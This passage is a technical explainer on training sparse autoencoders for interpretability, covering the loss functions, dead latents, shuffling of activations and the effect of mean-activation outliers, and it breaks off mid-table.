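# Training sparse autoencoders: initialization, normalization, schedules and dead latents

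## What a training run does and how it can fail

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a wide neural network with one hidden layer that learns to represent another network's internal activity as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs to get units that people can interpret. Most of this work concerns language models, though some groups now train SAEs on vision, protein and genomic models. Training needs no labels. It uses a large set of activations, the vectors that a network produces at a given layer, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The SAE learns to reproduce those vectors while using few of its hidden units at a time.

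Many individual neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, with each concept lying along its own direction instead of in its own neuron. An activation would then be a weighted sum of the directions for the concepts present. With more directions than dimensions, many different weighted sums produce the same activation, so the activation alone doesn't determine which one is right. Only a few of a model's concepts should be relevant to any one token, so the SAE narrows the choice by looking for a sparse sum, one with few terms.

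The researcher chooses how many directions to learn. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 directions. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 16 million directions on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, a scale at which a failed run is expensive.

### The equations and the loss

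Let x be an activation, a vector of length d, and let n be the number of hidden units, or latents. An SAE computes

```
z_pre = W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc
z     = σ(z_pre)
x̂     = W_dec z + b_pre
```

The autoencoder first subtracts a learned vector, the pre-encoder bias b_pre, from the activations to shift them towards zero. Each latent has its own row in the encoder matrix W_enc and its own bias in b_enc. The latent's pre-activation is the dot product of its row with the shifted activation, plus its bias. The activation function σ then sets most pre-activations to zero, which gives the latent values z. The columns of the decoder matrix W_dec are the learned directions. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these columns, each weighted by its latent's value in z, plus b_pre.

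Training minimizes the squared error plus a charge for using latents, averaged over many activations:

```
L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)
```

The penalty S(z) measures how far z is from sparse, and the sparsity coefficient λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to reconstruction accuracy. A λ from one paper may not suit another, because papers scale the loss differently. For example, Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the d coordinates but sum the penalty over latents, so the equivalent λ in a loss that sums both is d times larger.

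Three ways of getting sparsity are common.

**ReLU with an L1 penalty.** ReLU replaces negative pre-activations with zero, and S(z) is the sum of the latents' values. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but a count has no useful gradient. The L1 sum also penalizes the size of active latents, which biases their values toward zero, an effect called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one latent, a true value of 1 and λ = 1. The loss is (1 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 1/2, so the SAE reconstructs half the true value even though z = 1 would reconstruct it exactly. L1 training also has to control the length of the decoder columns, because halving every latent's value and doubling the columns cuts the penalty in half without changing x̂.

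Gao and colleagues use a TopK activation, which keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the squared error, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for the sparsity coefficient λ that produces it. On GPT-2 small, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at equal sparsity, and the gap widened as the number of latents n grew. However, TopK makes every token use exactly k latents, which Gao and colleagues consider probably suboptimal.

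**JumpReLU.** Each latent has a learned threshold θ. A pre-activation above θ passes through unchanged, and one below it becomes zero. A ReLU latent can suppress weak false matches only by lowering its encoder bias, which also lowers its activations on true matches. A threshold avoids this. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) pairs the function with a penalty on the number of active latents. Both the function's output and this count change only in jumps as θ varies, so the ordinary gradient for θ is zero. The method instead uses a straight-through estimator, an artificial derivative that is nonzero when a pre-activation falls in a narrow window around θ. On Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, JumpReLU's reconstructions matched TopK's at any given sparsity and were often slightly better.

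### Why a silent latent gets no gradient

Sparsity has an awkward consequence for learning. For a ReLU latent i and a single token, the squared error and the penalty together give these gradients:

```
row i of W_enc:      (∂L/∂z_i) · σ′(z_pre,i) · (x − b_pre)
column i of W_dec:   −2 z_i (x − x̂)
```

When the pre-activation is negative, σ′ and z_i are both zero, so both gradients are zero, as is the gradient for the latent's encoder bias. This does no harm if the latent fires on some other token in the batch. But a latent that fires on no token at all gets zero gradient in every batch, so the loss never moves its weights towards a useful direction. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) point out in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that the same holds in a TopK SAE for a latent whose pre-activation is positive but never among the k largest.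 In a JumpReLU SAE, a pre-activation just below the threshold can still produce a gradient for the threshold, but not for the latent's weights.

A dead latent recovers by itself only if other parameters change. The shared bias b_pre may move, or the latents that outrank the dead latent may shrink. Some latents are dead from the start because the activations are off-centre, and others die during training.

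### One training step

Before the first training step, the weights need starting values. For *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 3 language models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) fill the decoder with random columns of length 1 and copy its transpose into the encoder. They set the biases to zero and every threshold to 0.001. They then repeat a cycle that most SAE training shares, with variations.

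1. **Draw a batch.** The batch holds 4,096 activations. Bricken and colleagues used 8,192 and Gao and colleagues 131,072. Bricken and colleagues built their stock by running the language model over 40 million texts, taking 250 activations from each and shuffling them, so that every batch mixed many texts.
2. **Centre and scale.** One fixed number rescales all activations so that their mean squared length is 1. Raw lengths can differ between layers by orders of magnitude, and the rescaling lets the same settings work across them. Subtracting b_pre then centres the batch.
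3. **Encode.** The encoder computes the pre-activations, and the activation function zeroes most of them.
4. **Decode.** The decoder sums the active directions and adds b_pre back.
5. **Compute the loss.** Here λ climbs in a straight line from zero to its final value over the first 50,000 steps. Some recipes, including that of Gao and colleagues, add a term to the loss that gives dead latents a gradient. Others stop at intervals to give dead latents new weights.
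6. **Update.** Backpropagation yields a gradient for each weight. The code removes the part of each decoder column's gradient that would only change the column's length, and the optimizer, Adam, then moves the weights. The learning rate rises from a tenth of its full value to 7 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 1,000 steps.
7. **Fix the decoder norm.** The code rescales every decoder column to length 1.

Bricken and colleagues went through their version of this cycle a million times, using just over 8 billion activations.

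### Four measures

A toy case shows how researchers score the result. Take d = 2 and n = 5, with b_pre at zero. Four latents point along the positive and negative directions of the two axes, each with an encoder bias of −1. The fifth points elsewhere and has a bias so low that it stays silent. Three tokens pass through:

| Activation x | Active latents | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
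|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) | 1 | 9 |
| (0, 3) | 1 | (0, 2) | 1 | 9 |
| (−3, −3) | 2 | (−2, −2) | 2 | 18 |

**L0** is the average number of active latents per token, here 4/3, or about 1.3.

**Normalized MSE** divides the squared error by the squared error of always predicting the mean activation. The mean here is (0, 0), so the result is 4/36, about 0.11. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than predicting the mean.

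**Loss recovered** measures how well the language model predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x, on a scale where setting the activation to zero scores 0% and leaving it untouched scores 100%. If the prediction loss is 3.0 with the original activation, 10.0 with zero and 3.35 with the reconstruction, loss recovered is (10 − 3.35)/(10 − 3), or 95%. Scores run high because the model predicts so poorly with the activation set to zero. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues reached 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

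**The share of dead latents** is 1 in 5, or 20%, if a latent counts as dead after three tokens without firing. Thresholds used in practice vary and are far longer. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, while Bricken and colleagues used a window of 12,500 training steps, or about 102 million activations. The share means little without the threshold, because some latents fire extremely rarely. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains SAEs on synthetic data, found that many latents it had classed as dead still fired occasionally.

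Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs for *SAEBench* and found that better scores on the usual measures did not reliably lead to better performance on practical tasks.

### Common failures

**Many latents can die.** Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die in an SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small when they used no countermeasures. Dead latents waste computation and make reconstruction substantially worse. They also leave the SAE with fewer usable latents than its nominal size suggests. If 70% of the latents in an SAE of 32,000 die, only about 9,600 remain. The share that dies depends heavily on the network the SAE is trained on. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with the same configuration on different networks and found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

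**Latents that fire on almost everything.** Researchers usually call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. In the JumpReLU experiments on Gemma 2 9B, dense latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a 131,000-latent SAE, or at most about 80 latents. Dense latents are not always a training fault. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions spanned by an SAE's dense latents from Gemma 2 2B activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. Far fewer dense latents formed. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, which suggests that dense latents represent signals that really are present on most tokens. Some of them tracked a token's position in its sentence or paragraph.

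**Near-duplicate latents.** Two latents can end up with almost the same decoder direction. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains why the loss permits this. If two latents have the same encoder row, they fire together, and merging them lowers the sparsity penalty without reducing accuracy. If only their decoder columns match, they can fire on different tokens, and merging them would not lower the penalty. In one SAE on the small language model Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times but only 7 times together. Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations had a similar effect on its predictions. How common duplicates are depends on the cosine similarity threshold, which Zhang and Wang set at 0.7. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling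 in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that even the SAEs with an excess of near-copies had only 10 to 100 latents above 0.97, although the share was larger on the vision model Inception-v1.

**Divergence.** Sometimes the loss shoots up and training does not recover. Gao and colleagues had to cap the size of the gradients to keep their GPT-4 SAEs stable at higher learning rates. Their extra loss term for dead latents very occasionally produced invalid numbers, and they set the term to zero when that happened. Bricken and colleagues report that giving dead latents new weights makes the loss jump, and that doing it too often makes training diverge.

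### Ablations and disclosed settings

In an ablation, researchers change or remove one training choice, keep the rest fixed and report what happened. A disclosed setting only tells readers what a laboratory did. The *Gemma Scope 2* recipe above consists mostly of disclosed settings, since McDougall and colleagues list their optimizer settings and starting weights without comparing them with alternatives. The evidence from Bricken and colleagues falls in between. They say that ablations support their changes to the standard autoencoder, but they offer intuition and anecdotal evidence instead of rigorous experiments because the changes came at different times and can interact.

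A disclosed setting is a useful starting point because it shows that a run can succeed with that choice, but it doesn't show whether the choice helped. Gao and colleagues scaled their encoder's starting weights so that the first reconstructions would match the inputs in size. When they tested the scaling, it made no difference in SAEs whose encoder rows started parallel to their decoder columns, and it hurt slightly without that parallel start. Ablations also have limits, since most cover one model and one size of SAE, and changing one setting can affect how well another works. When Gao and colleagues removed b_enc from a TopK SAE on GPT-2 small, the final error stayed the same but training converged a little more slowly. They suspected that the encoder's learning rate was confounding the comparison, but did not investigate further.

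## Collecting and shuffling the activations

Researchers collect activations by running the language model on text, usually text similar to its pretraining data. The model processes the text in contexts, which are sequences of tokens up to a set length that varies widely between recipes. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, which they say may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, cut documents at 1,024 tokens.

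Activations take up far more space than text. One vector from Gemma 2 9B fills about 14 KiB at 32-bit precision, so 8 billion of them need about 100 TiB. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) saved about 20 PiB of activations to train more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. Storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than generating them again, and it let the team retrain SAEs at a different sparsity later. Generating activations on the fly makes more sense when disk space is short, disks are slow, or researchers already know every setting they will train.

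Reading the stored activations back fast enough is also difficult. An SAE is so shallow that a training step takes only milliseconds, and training one on Gemma 2 9B requires more than 1 GiB of activations per second to avoid waiting for data. Lieberum and colleagues put servers between the disks and the training jobs. Each server keeps a buffer of batches from its own slice of the data, and several jobs on the same layer draw from it. Jobs that run at different speeds can receive different data in a different order, which adds a little variation between SAEs.

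Collecting activations from the largest models also takes a lot of compute. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. The activations took up about 33 TB after compression. A node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second, so ten nodes could finish in about six hours.

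### Why neighbouring tokens are a problem

A language model produces activations in document order. Tokens from one document share a language, a topic and a format, and attention copies information from earlier tokens into later ones. As a result, their activations are correlated, and so are the gradients computed from them.

This matters because each training step averages the gradients of a batch to cancel out noise. Averaging B independent gradients divides the variance by B, but correlated gradients cancel less. Take a single weight, and let ρ be the correlation between the gradients of two tokens from the same context. Let r be the average number of other tokens in the batch that share a given token's context. If tokens from different contexts are independent, the variance of the average is

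```
Var = (σ² / B) · (1 + rρ)
```

where σ² is the variance for one token. The batch is then only as informative as B / (1 + rρ) independent tokens.

Suppose the buffer holds 2¹⁹ = 524,288 tokens, from 4,096 contexts of 128 tokens each. A random batch of 4,096 tokens draws from about 2,600 of these contexts, since some supply several tokens and others none. On average, a token shares the batch with about one other token from its context, so r is about 1. Without shuffling, the batch consists of 32 whole contexts and r is 127.

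| Correlation ρ | Effective batch, unshuffled | Effective batch, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,800 | 4,060 |
| 0.1 | 299 | 3,730 |
| 1 | 32 | 2,060 |

The values of ρ are illustrative. Even at 0.1, the unshuffled batch loses more than nine-tenths of its effective size, although the model and the SAE do the same amount of computation. The gradient is still correct on average, but it is noisier. The noise is also uneven across latents. A latent for Portuguese text gets no gradient from most unshuffled batches, then a burst of similar gradients when a Portuguese document arrives.

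### Buffers in practice

Shuffling the whole dataset once solves the problem, if the dataset fits on disk. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal notes from Anthropic, shuffle all the rows of their dataset and train with batches of 32,768. They say they have not extensively ablated all the decisions in their setup. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) also shuffles on disk before training, because a machine with eight A100 GPUs reads activations at well over 1 GB per second, too fast to shuffle them during the run.

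Other recipes shuffle within a window. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in buckets of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but had not checked this systematically. McDougall and colleagues used the same method for *Gemma Scope 2*. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses a buffer of a million tokens, and describes this as a reasonably uniform shuffle that avoids storing activations on disk.

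The open-source library SAELens provides a mixing buffer for activations that arrive in document order. The buffer fills with activations, shuffles them, outputs half as batches and keeps the other half, then refills and shuffles again. Each new set of documents mixes with leftovers from earlier ones, so a batch draws on more documents than one fill of the buffer would supply.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which trains a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of a model's layers, adds a second safeguard. It keeps only 512 random tokens from each sequence and refills a buffer of 163,840 positions before every draw of 8,192. The buffer therefore holds tokens from at least 320 sequences, though the language model still has to process the discarded tokens.

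Buffer size alone says little about how well a recipe mixes. What counts is the share of the buffer that one batch takes, multiplied by the number of tokens that each context puts in:

| Setup | Buffer | Batch | Tokens kept per context | Tokens per context in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example above | 524,288 | 4,096 | 128 | 1 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | about 1,000,000 | 4,096 | 1,024 (assumed) | 4 |
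| *Cross-Layer TopK* | 163,840 | 8,192 | 512 | 26 |
| SAELens, classifier example | 32,768 | 4,096 | 256 | 32 |

The 1,024 listed for Lieberum and colleagues is the length of their evaluation sequences. The last column applies to a freshly filled buffer, and the number is lower for contexts that have already had some of their tokens removed.

Example settings in library guides can leave activations poorly mixed if users copy them without accounting for context length. The llamascopium guide *Train Sparse Autoencoders* sets a buffer of four batches of 4,096 tokens. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, that buffer would hold 16 documents, and each batch would contain about 256 tokens from each document. The SAELens tutorial *Training SAEs* uses a larger buffer of 64 groups of 16 prompts, which holds 262,144 tokens from 1,024 prompts of 256 tokens each.

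### Does shuffling improve the result?

Nearly every recipe shuffles the activations, but there is little evidence that this makes a better SAE. Arthur Conmy, a co-author of both Gemma Scope papers, ran an early test without shuffling on a one-layer language model, using the buffer, context and batch sizes of the worked example. His three unshuffled SAEs were all on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other run in the comparison beat any of them on both L0 and loss recovered. He had expected training to get much worse.

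Conmy was surprised by this result and very cautious about it. He had stopped many runs early, including the shuffling runs, though he thought this made the result stronger if anything. His data loader already shuffled the order of the documents but kept each document's tokens together. On another model, with different code, he couldn't tell whether shuffling helped or hurt, and the effect looked small either way. He also pointed out that L0 and loss recovered don't measure whether latents are interpretable, and he did not recommend giving up shuffling.

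Leo Gao, the lead author of the GPT-4 autoencoder work, wrote in a forum comment that he is confident unshuffled training eventually converges to the same result if the learning rate and batch size are well tuned. He guessed from preliminary experiments and intuition that it is probably much less efficient. This fits the variance formula, since more tokens or smaller steps can average away the extra noise. In Gao's limiting case, a batch that contains 64 copies of the same data is only as useful as a batch 64 times smaller, yet the full batch still has to go through the model.

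Another researcher doubted that training on whole contexts would lose much efficiency at the batch size Gao's team used. A batch of 131,072 tokens made of whole 64-token contexts still covers 2,048 contexts, and he expected it to train about as well as random tokens. Gao put an 80% chance on whole contexts being substantially less efficient, even with the best settings for each method. His team had found that autoencoders learned about as much per token with batches of 131,072 as with batches of 4,096, so the larger batch was not already wasting tokens.

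Their disagreement is about the size of ρ. With 63 neighbours per token, a correlation of 0.1 would cut the effective batch about sevenfold, while a correlation of 0.001 would cut it by about 6%. The doubter later allowed that ρ may grow with the model, because a larger model carries more shared information from token to token than one that predicts each token from the previous one alone. That would also help explain Conmy's result, because a one-layer model has little room to build up such information. He suggested a quick check: comparing the cosine similarity of activations within a context with the similarity across contexts.

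No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained the same SAE with and without shuffling while keeping everything else fixed. Some recipes skip shuffling. For example, *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) builds each batch of 131,072 tokens from 64 whole sequences. This shows that training without shuffling can work, but the paper includes no shuffled run for comparison.

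End-to-end training can't shuffle activations because it feeds the reconstruction back into the language model and penalizes changes in the model's predictions, so the tokens of a sequence have to stay together. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) tested whether the resulting correlation does harm by fine-tuning SAEs with 65,000 latents on 25 million tokens, using batches of either 2 or 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Scores on the SAEBench tests differed only slightly. Correlation should have done more harm with 2 sequences per batch, so this is mild evidence that it does little harm. But neither run was shuffled, and both started from SAEs that had already finished ordinary training.

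### How many different activations are needed?

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, fixed the total number of training activations and varied how many of them were different. The runs ranged from using every activation once to going through a small stock 128 times. They trained on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that picks the largest pre-activations across a whole batch, so that tokens can use different numbers of latents.

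A small stock of activations is a problem because some concepts never appear in it, and reusing the same tokens doesn't add them. If a concept occurs in a share p of tokens, a stock of U independent tokens misses it with probability (1 − p)^U. For a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens, a stock of 1 million misses it about 90% of the time, and a stock of 20 million about 14% of the time.

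Koriagin and colleagues measured explained variance, which is 1 minus the normalized MSE. With 16,000 latents and 128 million training tokens, it rose from 0.580 when training reused a stock of 1 million activations to 0.639 when every activation was new. Most of the gain came from the first increases in stock size. At 1.28 billion training tokens, the same SAE came within 0.005 of its best score with only 20 million different activations, each used 64 times. An SAE with 128,000 latents needed 160 million to come as close to its best score. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with 32,000 latents levelled off at the same stock size as BatchTopK.

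Reusing activations cuts storage for the smallest SAE at the largest budget from 9.54 TiB to 153 GiB. That fits in the memory of a large server, where a complete shuffle is easy, so reuse may remove much of the reason for shuffling in small windows. The storage needed depends on the tolerance. At 640 million training tokens, an SAE with 32,000 latents needs 40 million different activations to come within 0.005 of the best score and 80 million to come within 0.0025. Each configuration was trained only once, so the smallest differences could be noise.

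### First tokens and extreme norms

Most recipes discard the activations of some tokens. Lieberum and colleagues discard those of the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and those of padding tokens, which bring short texts up to length. *Llama Scope* places a start marker before every document, then excludes the activations of both the start and end markers. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* and *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* use similar filters. None of the four papers tests the effect of this filtering.

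The beginning-of-sequence token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its activation is the same in every context and repeated copies give the SAE no new information. In many models this activation is also much longer than the others. Suppose it is 30 times as long as each of the others in a 128-token context. Its squared length is then 900 times theirs, so it makes up about 88% of the total and has a similar share of the weight in the squared error. Scaling the activations to a mean squared length of 1 would leave the ordinary tokens with a mean squared length of about 0.12, and the sparsity penalty would weigh about eight times more heavily on them than intended.

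Dropping the first position doesn't always solve this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of variance in a model's middle layer that lies along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. Excluding the first position cut that share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B because extreme activations also occur at other positions. A filter that works for one model can therefore do almost nothing for another, so the share needs to be measured again after filtering.

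Such outliers can also make a poor SAE look good. Delisle and Tan's Qwen SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. To fix this, they keep every token but remove the first principal component from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. At the same TopK sparsity, this reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested. They trained these SAEs on 5 million tokens of WikiText, each used about 16 times, a smaller dataset than any that Koriagin and colleagues found sufficient.

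## The activation mean and the bias terms

Filtering out extreme tokens still leaves another kind of outlier. In some networks, a few coordinates of the activation vector are large and nearly constant across tokens. Simon and colleagues call these dimension-level outliers. Because they barely vary, they carry little information about the input, but they add a large fixed offset to every activation. If an SAE's biases start at zero, this offset determines which latents can fire at initialization.

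### How an offset silences latents

Let w be a latent's encoder row and μ the mean activation. With both biases at zero, the latent's pre-activation is

```
w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)
```

The term w·μ is the same for every token, so a latent can distinguish between tokens only through w·(x − μ). Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If the latent's weight on the large coordinate is +0.01, that coordinate adds 10 to every pre-activation. The varying term is only about 1, so the latent fires on every token. If the weight is −0.01, the coordinate subtracts 10 and the latent never fires. Only latents whose weight on the large coordinate is very close to zero still respond to the content of the token.

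Simon and colleagues measure the problem with a ratio they call outlier severity:

```
γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖s‖
```

Here s is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. Its norm is the typical distance of an activation from the mean, so γ = 15 means that the offset is 15 times as long as that distance.

A latent is dead-by-ReLU if its pre-activation is negative on every token. In a TopK SAE, a latent can also have positive pre-activations but never rank among the k largest, because latents that point more closely along μ outrank it on every token. Simon and colleagues call such a latent dead-by-TopK.

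The share of latents that start out dead-by-ReLU follows from γ alone. Encoder rows start as random vectors of length 1, and the dot product of such a vector with any fixed vector v is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖v‖/√d. Across latents, the constant term w·μ therefore has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. Across tokens, a latent's varying term has a standard deviation of about ‖s‖/√d. In a sample of N tokens, the largest value of the varying term is about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A latent is dead if w·μ is so negative that even this largest value can't lift the pre-activation above zero, which happens with probability

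```
P(dead-by-ReLU) = Φ(−C / γ)
```

The dimension d cancels out, so the formula applies equally to networks of different widths. For 100,000 tokens, C is about 4.26.

In a TopK SAE, a latent has to clear a higher bar than zero. When γ is large, the constant terms differ so much between latents that nearly the same k latents win on every token. The bar is then roughly the value that only a fraction k/n of the constant terms exceed, and the formula becomes

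```
P(dead in a TopK SAE) ≈ Φ(t_k − C / γ),   t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)
```

This counts every latent that never reaches the top k, including those whose pre-activations are always negative. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, t_k is 2.42.

| γ | C / γ | Dead-by-ReLU | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.26 | 0.001% | approximation not valid |
| 5 | 0.85 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 0.28 | 39% | 98% |

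The TopK approximation becomes accurate above a γ of about 3. As γ grows, the dead-by-ReLU share approaches 50%, since half of all random rows point away from μ. The dead share under TopK approaches 1 − k/n, or 99.2% here, which leaves 64 latents that fire on every input. Sample size has little effect. At γ = 5, the dead-by-ReLU share is about 23% for 10,000 tokens and 17% for a million.

### Testing the formula

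Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on synthetic activations, where they could set γ directly. The share of dead latents rose with γ for every combination of SAE width and k they tried. Changing γ through the standard deviations, with the mean held fixed, gave the same curves as changing it through the mean.

They then measured γ and the share of dead latents at random initialization for 454 combinations of model and layer from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired on 100,000 held-out tokens. The Spearman rank correlation with γ, which equals 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.82 for the dead-by-ReLU share and 0.89 for the dead-by-TopK share. They fitted no parameters to the data.

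These correlations show that γ ranks layers well, but the formula can overestimate the percentage of dead latents. Some layers of the protein models ESM3 and ESM2-650M had 5% to 15% fewer dead-by-ReLU latents than it predicts. Their activations have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so a rare token can raise a latent above zero even though the formula counts it as dead. In one layer of ESM3, the largest value of the varying term was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3.

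Simon and colleagues applied LayerNorm before measuring γ. LayerNorm subtracts from each token's activation the average of its own coordinates and rescales the result to a standard size. Without it, differences in length between activation vectors inflate s and make γ look too small, although rescaling a vector doesn't change the signs or order of its pre-activations when the biases are zero. LayerNorm raised γ by a median factor of 2.5 across the layers of GPT-2 and 5.3 across those of the vision model DINOv3-7B. On DINOv3-7B, γ measured without LayerNorm even correlated negatively with the share of dead latents, at −0.61.

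### Why training repairs the damage slowly

The bias b_pre can learn the mean, and once it does, the constant term disappears. This works when γ is small, but Simon and colleagues found that at high γ it takes longer than most training runs last. A common view is that researchers don't need to remove the mean themselves. For example, Sam Stevens's guide to training SAEs, last updated in November 2025, recommends starting the decoder bias at zero and letting the model learn the mean.

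They tracked dead latents in synthetic runs of up to 2 million steps. At γ = 20, the dead-by-TopK latents revived within about 200,000 steps, because the live latents that had always filled the top k shrank during training, which let others into the top k. The dead-by-ReLU share fell much more slowly and had not quite reached zero at the end. At γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

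With b_pre frozen, the dead-by-TopK latents revived almost as before, but the dead-by-ReLU latents stayed dead for the whole run. This showed that changes in b_pre had been reviving the dead-by-ReLU latents, since only the shared bias can raise the pre-activation of a latent that gets no gradient of its own.

The bias learned more slowly as γ rose:

| γ | Share of the mean that b_pre had learned |
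|---|---|
| 5 or less | about 99% after 200,000 steps |
| about 20 | about 90% after 2 million steps |
| 30 or more | 50% to 70% after 2 million steps |

The bias b_pre can be slow to learn the activation mean, partly because it is added, while encoder weights multiply the input. When the input is large, a tiny change in a weight has a large effect, but the bias has to move the full length of the mean. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ a bias coordinate can move only about 10 in 100,000 steps. The mean activation of AlphaFold3 has a norm of about 80,000. After 100,000 steps, b_pre had learned less than 0.3% of the mean in AlphaFold3, in a layer of ESM3 and in a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5.

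Live latents also slow the bias's approach to the mean. They learn to reconstruct the mean within about 100,000 steps, which shrinks the error that would otherwise move the bias. To isolate this effect, Simon and colleagues froze all the weights at γ = 20 and trained only the bias. It reached about 99% of the mean in 120,000 steps, compared with about 87% after a million steps of ordinary training.

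γ predicts how many latents start dead, but the speed of recovery depends on the norm of μ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and both started with about 98% of latents dead, as the TopK formula predicts. But the norm of μ is 160 times as large for AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for ESM3.

Simon and colleagues trained on activations at their original scale, which matters when applying their results to other recipes. Scaling every activation down by a constant leaves γ and the initial share of dead latents unchanged, but shortens the distance the bias has to travel. In a recipe that scales the mean squared length to 1, the length of the mean activation is at most 1. At a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, the bias could cover that distance in about 14,000 steps if its gradient kept pointing the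 same way. Competition from live latents would remain, so scaling probably makes recovery faster but doesn't guarantee it.

### Why AuxK does not speed it up

AuxK, an extra loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, doesn't solve this problem. It applies a ReLU to the dead latents' pre-activations, so a latent with a negative pre-activation still gets no gradient. AuxK doesn't help the bias indirectly either, since b_pre learned the mean at almost the same speed with and without it for every γ from 8 to 50 that Simon and colleagues tested.

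AuxK still reduces the number of dead latents at moderate γ, but for a different reason. Early in training, latents that point along μ increase their activations to reconstruct it. Once they capture the mean, their activations fall, and so does the value needed to enter the top k. This lets dead-by-TopK latents back in, but it also pushes some latents below zero, where they become dead-by-ReLU. Simon and colleagues call this collateral death. Collateral death offset about half of the revival at γ = 20 and nearly all of it at γ = 30. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the dead-by-TopK share fell by 79 percentage points while the dead-by-ReLU share rose by 76.

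AuxK gives the dead-by-TopK latents a gradient during this period, which keeps many of their pre-activations above zero. In the synthetic runs, it prevented nearly all collateral death up to a γ of about 20 but had almost no effect at 30. At high γ, most dead-by-ReLU latents were dead from the start, and AuxK can't give them a gradient.

### Centring the activations

The simplest remedy is to start b_pre at the mean instead of zero. The pre-activation is then w·(x − μ) + b_enc, which removes the constant term before the first training step. This is equivalent to subtracting the mean from the data, but it needs no extra computation while the SAE runs.

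Centring reduced the share of latents that were dead before training from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, without AuxK. The difference persisted through training. At layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of an ordinary run and about 25% with AuxK, while the centred SAE had almost no dead latents throughout.

To check whether the revived latents represented anything useful, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts, taken from the protein database Swiss-Prot, had at least one matching latent. A latent matched if a classifier based on it alone reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.7. They chose the 187 from a list of 833, keeping those that an earlier protein model had represented at least moderately well.

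| Number of latents n | Concepts found, b_pre from zero | Concepts found, centred |
|---|---|---|
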